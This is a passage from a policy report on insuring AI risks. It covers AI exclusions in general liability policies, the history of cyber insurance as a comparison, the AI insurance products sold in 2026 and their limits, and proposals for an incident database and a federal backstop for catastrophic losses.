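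Trout and colleagues imagine a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage, followed by several trillion dollars in lost economic output if insurers withdraw cover and businesses stop adopting AI. Insurance Business describes this as a scenario, not a forecast. The figures measure damage to the whole economy, and most of that damage might be uninsured, as it was after NotPetya. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for catastrophes below $50 billion but almost none above that level, where governments would have to provide most of the money.

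### An exclusion for shared failures

If accumulation is the main danger, insurers could exclude shared failures and keep covering isolated mistakes. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which insurers write affirmative cover for AI but exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, at least until insurers can measure that risk. They also think it prudent to exclude AI from older policies, as long as insurers offer AI cover elsewhere.

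ISO's CG 40 47 excludes a chatbot error whether it happens at one shop or at 10,000. The exclusion protects the insurer from a disaster, but it also removes customers' cover for ordinary accidents that the insurer could have pooled.

A narrower exclusion would be hard to write. If a chatbot changes a shelf's load limit from 30 kilograms to 80, an insurer might call that a failure of the underlying model even if it happened only once. The exclusion would therefore need to depend on how many businesses the fault had affected, much as Lloyd's required cyber insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks because they could disrupt whole countries. The shelving company's cover would then depend partly on what had happened to other businesses, and the company might have to wait months to learn whether it was covered.

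Proving what had gone wrong would also be hard. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers can't enforce an exclusion for failures at a model supplier unless the customer keeps suitable logs. A small company that copied a chatbot's answer into a leaflet two years ago probably has no such logs.

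## Whether separate AI insurance will follow, as cyber insurance did

An AI exclusion does less harm if the business can buy the missing cover elsewhere. Chubb's Evan Greenberg can imagine separate AI policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect the market to supply AI cover as it did cyber cover. CSIS says that cyber exclusions came first and standalone policies followed. It quotes Gretchen Hoff Varner, a Covington lawyer who has advised carriers on AI exclusions, as saying that insurers "made a business decision to exclude cyber losses" and create a new category of product. She says they are now doing the same with AI.

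Cyber insurance did become a large business, but it began before the main exclusions, and much of its later growth came from higher prices.

### From hacker policies to a $9 billion market

Banks could insure against some computer crime from the late 1970s, mainly by outsiders who got physical access to their systems. Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan's *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* dates the first policies against internet hacking to 1998. One, a kind of warranty from a security company, paid up to $20,000 per incident and $250,000 a year. Others offered $10 million or more, and the insurer Cigna required its customers to buy security monitoring too. Nearly all of these policies covered only the customer's own losses. In 2000 AIG began selling a broader policy, with a $25 million limit, that also covered other people's claims against the customer, including for libel or invasion of privacy.

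The cyber insurance market grew much more slowly than the industry had hoped. The Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, thought it could reach $2.5 billion by 2005. In 2019, insurers based in the US collected only $2.25 billion, according to NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). Adding foreign insurers' surplus lines sales brings the total to about $3.4 billion, so the forecast was probably about a decade too early.

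Then came ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers had not expected it. They doubled and tripled the premiums of many customers, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). NAIC's figures show the effect:

| Year | US cyber premiums, including foreign surplus lines insurers | Change | Policies in force |
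|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.1 billion | +21% | 4.0 million |
| 2021 | $6.5 billion | +61% | 3.7 million |
| 2022 | $9.7 billion | +48% | 3.9 million |
| 2023 | $9.8 billion | +2% | 4.4 million |
| 2024 | $9.1 billion | −7% | 4.4 million |

Cyber insurance premiums more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, while the number of policies fell slightly. Among US-based insurers, the average premium per policy rose from about $690 to $1,860. Some of that increase may reflect larger policies, but the market did not grow by reaching more businesses. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says that higher costs and narrower coverage led some customers to carry the risk themselves.

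Cyber insurance prices have since fallen for eight quarters in a row, through the first quarter of 2026, according to the credit rating agency AM Best, cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Claims equaled 53% of premiums in 2025, the highest share since the ransomware surge.

The rating agencies disagree about whether the US cyber insurance market is growing again. AM Best put US-based insurers' premiums at $7.5 billion in 2025, up from $7.1 billion, but Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) explains that most of the increase came from one insurer moving existing business to a US company. Fitch reported growth of nearly 11% and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026).

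None of these figures is close to the $16.6 billion that Abraham and Sharkey give for the US alone. They seem to have used a worldwide figure by mistake. Insurance Journal reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated the global market at $16.6 billion in 2024, with $10.5 billion of it in North America. Munich Re's estimates in Carrier Management (2025) are similar, at $15.3 billion worldwide and $10.6 billion in North America. The NAIC's $9.1 billion for the US is consistent with both, so Abraham and Sharkey overstate the US market by about 80%.

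Their prediction still holds after the correction, because $9 billion a year is a substantial business. But cyber is a small part of the insurance industry, at about 1% of total premiums according to Fitch's *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026).

Cyber insurance is also only partly separate from other insurance. In 2024, 55% of US cyber policies were endorsements to other policies, but they brought in only 4% of the premiums. An endorsement cost roughly $120 a year on average, compared with about $2,500 for a primary cyber policy. If AI cover develops the same way, large companies will buy standalone policies, and many small ones will pay a little extra to add modest cover to a policy they already have.

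### Separate cover came before the main exclusions

The first cyber insurance policies came before the exclusions. Businesses could buy hacker insurance in 1998 and a broader policy from AIG in 2000. London's virus exclusions and ISO's first data wording followed in 2001, and ISO's data-breach exclusions in 2014. By the time ISO issued CG 40 35 in December 2023, US businesses were already spending nearly $10 billion a year on cyber insurance. CSIS gives much the same dates, with the first cyber policies in the late 1990s and ISO's exclusions in the 2000s and 2010s.

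The exclusions probably helped the new policies sell, though Majuca and colleagues attribute the growth in demand mainly to more frequent attacks and to new laws on how companies handle electronic records. Majuca and colleagues also describe costly lawsuits over whether ordinary policies covered lost data. An Arizona court decided in 2000 that programming lost from a computer's memory was physical damage, while other courts ruled that various kinds of electronic information were not tangible property. Insurers responded with firmer exclusions and new products.

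One especially important California law required companies, from 2003, to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information, and many of those people sued. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance industry to the policies that insurers then designed for data breaches. It cites a 2015 study which found that a breach cost the average company $1.07 million in legal expenses, $990,000 to detect and investigate it, and $170,000 to notify people.

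More than half of that total was the company's own expense, which a CGL policy would not have paid even without an exclusion, so cyber insurers were selling new coverage. By contrast, EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that most AI policies are fairly narrow and that many of the risks they cover may already fall under existing insurance. A business has little reason to buy an AI policy if its general policy would silently cover the same claim.

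AI exclusions may create more demand for separate cover than the early cyber exclusions did, but the history of cyber insurance doesn't show that insurers have to exclude a risk before they can sell such cover.

### AI cover on sale in 2026

Insurers were selling AI cover before ISO's exclusions took effect. The dates and descriptions below come from CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*.

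| Product | Available since | What it pays for | Intended customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | An AI system performing below an agreed level | Mainly companies that guarantee their AI's performance to customers |
| AXA XL cyber endorsement | October 2024 | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI |
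| Armilla | April 2025 | Poor performance, invented or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Businesses using or selling AI |
| Coalition cyber policies | 2025 | AI-related cyber incidents, and from December 2025 the cost of responding to deepfakes | Cyber insurance customers |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Failures of AI agents | Companies whose agents pass AIUC's audit |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI | Medium-sized and large companies that use it |
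| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability | Small businesses |
| CFC | June 2026 | AI losses within seven existing product lines | Customers for those products |

Unlike ordinary liability insurance, Munich Re's policy covers a company's guarantee of how well its AI will perform. For example, a software company might promise customers that its AI will read at least 95% of their invoices correctly, and offer refunds if it doesn't. If accuracy drops to 90%, Munich Re reimburses the company for the refunds. Nobody has to prove negligence, and Munich Re can test the system before setting a price. This is one of the few kinds of AI insurance with a long record, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that such narrow guarantees can work. But the policy would not help the shelving company, which has promised nobody that its chatbot is accurate.

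Testudo's policy covers lawsuits brought while the policy is in force, whereas a CGL policy usually covers injuries that happen while it is in force. Testudo's approach spares the insurer the long wait for old claims, but a business that stops buying the cover could have no insurance for a mistake it has already made. If its chatbot gives bad advice in 2026, the business drops the policy in 2027 and the customer sues in 2028, the policy will probably not pay unless the business has arranged extra time to report claims.

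To get AIUC's cover, a company must meet AIUC's own standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Quarterly tests are manageable for a company like that, but probably not for a small business such as a garden centre with a chatbot on its website.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions. It found eight products publicly advertised as covering invented AI output, but none that covered employees using AI without their employer's permission. That is a serious gap for small businesses, which may have nobody tracking how employees use AI. No product covered losses that build up across many insurers because of one faulty model.

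The comparison records what insurers advertise, and the researchers warn that actual policy wording would confirm cover in far fewer cases. For example, if a fake video of the chief executive persuades an employee to send $200,000 to a criminal, Coalition's deepfake endorsement pays for responding to the incident, but whether the company recovers the $200,000 depends on its crime or fraud cover.

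These products also don't clearly replace the coverage that CG 40 47 removes. Most of their descriptions emphasise poor performance, intellectual property and cyber incidents, whereas a CGL policy covers bodily injury and property damage. A business whose insurer attaches the exclusion would have to ask whether a new AI policy covers bodily injury before relying on it.

A few companies both exclude AI risk and insure it. Chubb has filed AI exclusions, but it is also one of the insurers behind a Google Cloud insurance programme that added an AI endorsement in May 2025. This is close to the combination of exclusions and separate cover that Greenberg described, although the cover is tied to one cloud provider.

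RAND found no standalone AI policy in admitted filings, but that is weak evidence about whether the market is growing, because the admitted market is a poor place to look for early signs of a new kind of cover. Surplus lines insurers, which operate outside the admitted market, collected 61% of US-based insurers' cyber premiums by 2024, up from 27% in 2019.

### Limits of $25 million to $50 million

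Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. CSIS compares those limits with AI lawsuits that already run into billions of dollars. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 30 times AIUC's limit. EconoFact reports that a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million in 2025, nearly five times AIUC's limit, over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

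Even the largest AI companies can't buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, equal to a fifth of Anthropic's settlement. Both companies have considered insuring themselves, including through captives, which are insurers that a business owns and funds to cover its own losses. A captive may help its owner manage costs, but it doesn't increase the cover that other businesses can buy.

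These limits are high enough for most businesses. The shelving company's CGL limit is $1 million, so a $25 million AI policy would be far more than it needs. Comparing the limits with Anthropic's settlement shows that AI developers are underinsured, but a shop trying to replace its lost cover is more likely to struggle with the price, the application questions, or finding an insurer willing to cover it.

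AI limits also look reasonable compared with early cyber limits. Within two years of the first AI liability policies, AIUC's limit was twice what AIG offered for cyber in 2000, before adjusting for inflation. Insurers will need reinsurers' support to raise limits much further. According to the NAIC, cyber insurers worldwide passed on 50% to 65% of their premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and five reinsurers took about 62% of that business. If those reinsurers decided they already had too much exposure to the same AI models, AI insurers would struggle to grow.

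Some businesses will look to their cyber policies instead, but insurers are restricting those too. CSIS reports that some cyber and professional policies now have sublimits, which cap payouts for AI losses at a small fraction of the overall limit. Under a $5 million cyber policy with a $250,000 sublimit for AI, for example, a company with a $1 million AI loss would have to pay $750,000 itself, even though the policy appears to cover AI.

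Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, criticises cyber insurers that exclude AI altogether or don't mention it. Silent AI is therefore now also present in the policies that insurers created to deal with silent cyber.

### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Separate AI insurance might also make AI safer if insurers charge careful customers less. The US Department of Homeland Security had a similar hope for cyber insurance. In 2012 it gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, believing that companies would improve their security to get cover or reduce their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that the market grew but did little to strengthen its customers' security.

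Researchers found that cyber insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires to assess companies' security. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set the price by the company's revenue and industry, so a retailer that spent $500,000 on better security might pay the same premium as a careless competitor of the same size.

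Insurers also learned less from claims than one might expect. The lawyers they provided after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because the injured parties might use the record in court. Insurers then lacked good evidence of which safeguards worked.

When cyber insurance was still a small market, Majuca and colleagues described application forms with about 250 questions, followed by physical inspections and technical tests of the customer's network. They expected discounts for good security to make companies safer. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers now avoid intrusive checks partly because they fear losing customers to competitors. AIUC may face the same pressure to drop its quarterly tests if rivals offer similar cover without them.

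Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on some controls to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if governments relied on insurers to make AI safer, but did the research before joining.

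Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require such controls. They disagree with Trout about how much difference this makes, and neither side measures how many attacks the requirements prevented. Trout has shown that insurers can spread a useful precaution, but Schwarcz and Wolff better explain why insurers did so little for so long.

Trout also argues that crude pricing can still discourage risky activity, because a company that does more business pays a higher premium. This works less well for AI, because a premium based on sales doesn't reflect how much a business uses AI. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), even Trout finds much less potential for insurers to reduce small risks and product accidents than catastrophic risks. The everyday injuries that CGL policies cover belong to the first group.

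Cyber insurance made money despite poor risk control. The insurance broker Howden found that claims and expenses together averaged 70% of premiums worldwide, according to NAIC. Cyber insurers earned those profits with patchy data about a changing risk, which weakens the carriers' argument that they have too little loss history to cover AI. They charged enough, limited how much they sold and raised prices when they misjudged the risk. Customers bore much of the cost of those mistakes through doubled and tripled premiums.

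### Who pays until the market develops

CSIS argues that AI companies' contracts shift the cost of mistakes towards the businesses that use their products. Large businesses can absorb some of that cost or buy specialist insurance. Small ones often can't, and the people they injure may have to bear the remaining cost.

Suppose the shelving company's insurer has attached CG 40 47 to the policy and refuses the $300,000 claim. A silent policy would have paid both the damages and the legal fees. Instead, the company spends $50,000 on its own defence, loses, and has $150,000 left. The customer can collect only half of the damages, and the company goes out of business. Under terms like OpenAI's, the company might recover a few hundred dollars from the chatbot's provider.

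CSIS warns that many, perhaps most, American businesses are "effectively prohibited" from an activity they can't insure. It compares the AI exclusions with the sanctions that cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. The tankers couldn't unload at most ports without insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

An AI exclusion has a smaller effect than the comparison implies. Ports required the tankers to have insurance, but no general rule requires a shop to insure its chatbot. Businesses used computers for decades without insuring them against cyber attacks. The US has more than 30 million businesses, most of them very small, and only 4.4 million cyber policies, so at most about one in seven has cover. FedEx had no cyber insurance when NotPetya hit it. In a survey that Phillips cites, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business,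 which suggests that many have adopted it without deciding who would pay for its mistakes.

CSIS's warning is much stronger where a customer or lender insists on proof of cover. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism. Trout recounts that major construction projects stalled because banks often would not lend without that cover. A hospital might similarly require a software supplier to have insurance that applies to AI. If the exclusion left the supplier unable to buy it, the supplier would lose the contract. The shelving company would more likely keep using the chatbot without knowing that it has no cover.

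### Incident data and a federal backstop

CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to build a database of AI incidents. Companies would report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots have reported near misses to NASA since 1976. Companies would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting. Congress did not pass a broad law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California passed its data breach law.

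The database would help insurers see what goes wrong, but they would need more information to set a price. If hospitals reported 200 chatbot errors, an insurer would still need to know how many times they had used the chatbots and what the errors had cost. Companies may be reluctant to report voluntarily if an injured person's lawyer could obtain the report. CSIS recognises that Congress would have to pass a law to prevent that, although it says the voluntary part of the system could start without one.

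CSIS also proposes that state regulators set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI expressly, covers it silently or excludes it. This resembles the Lloyd's rule on cyber, but Lloyd's did not allow policies to stay silent, so CSIS's version would be weaker unless regulators also required insurers to change the wording. Businesses would still learn more from these declarations than from a list of filings.

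CSIS also recommends licensing independent organisations to verify companies' AI systems, so that insurers would not have to rely on their customers' own claims about how safe the systems are. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Connecticut plans to license up to five such organisations in a pilot from July 2027.

For catastrophes, CSIS suggests a federal backstop, in which the government pays the part of a very large loss that private insurers can't. It prefers the model Congress created for nuclear accidents in 1957. Trout and colleagues sketched a version for AI in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry-funded pool would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions. If the pool's share were $20 billion, the government would pay $9.5 billion of a $30 billion loss.

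A federal backstop would address the fear that one faulty model could bankrupt insurers, and might persuade some of them to offer more AI cover. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for better loss data before setting its size. It also wants the law to define in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides, to avoid a repeat of Merck's long dispute over the war exclusion. That definition would be as hard to write as an exclusion for shared failures, because an official would have to decide whether thousands of injuries at unrelated businesses came from the same fault in the same model.
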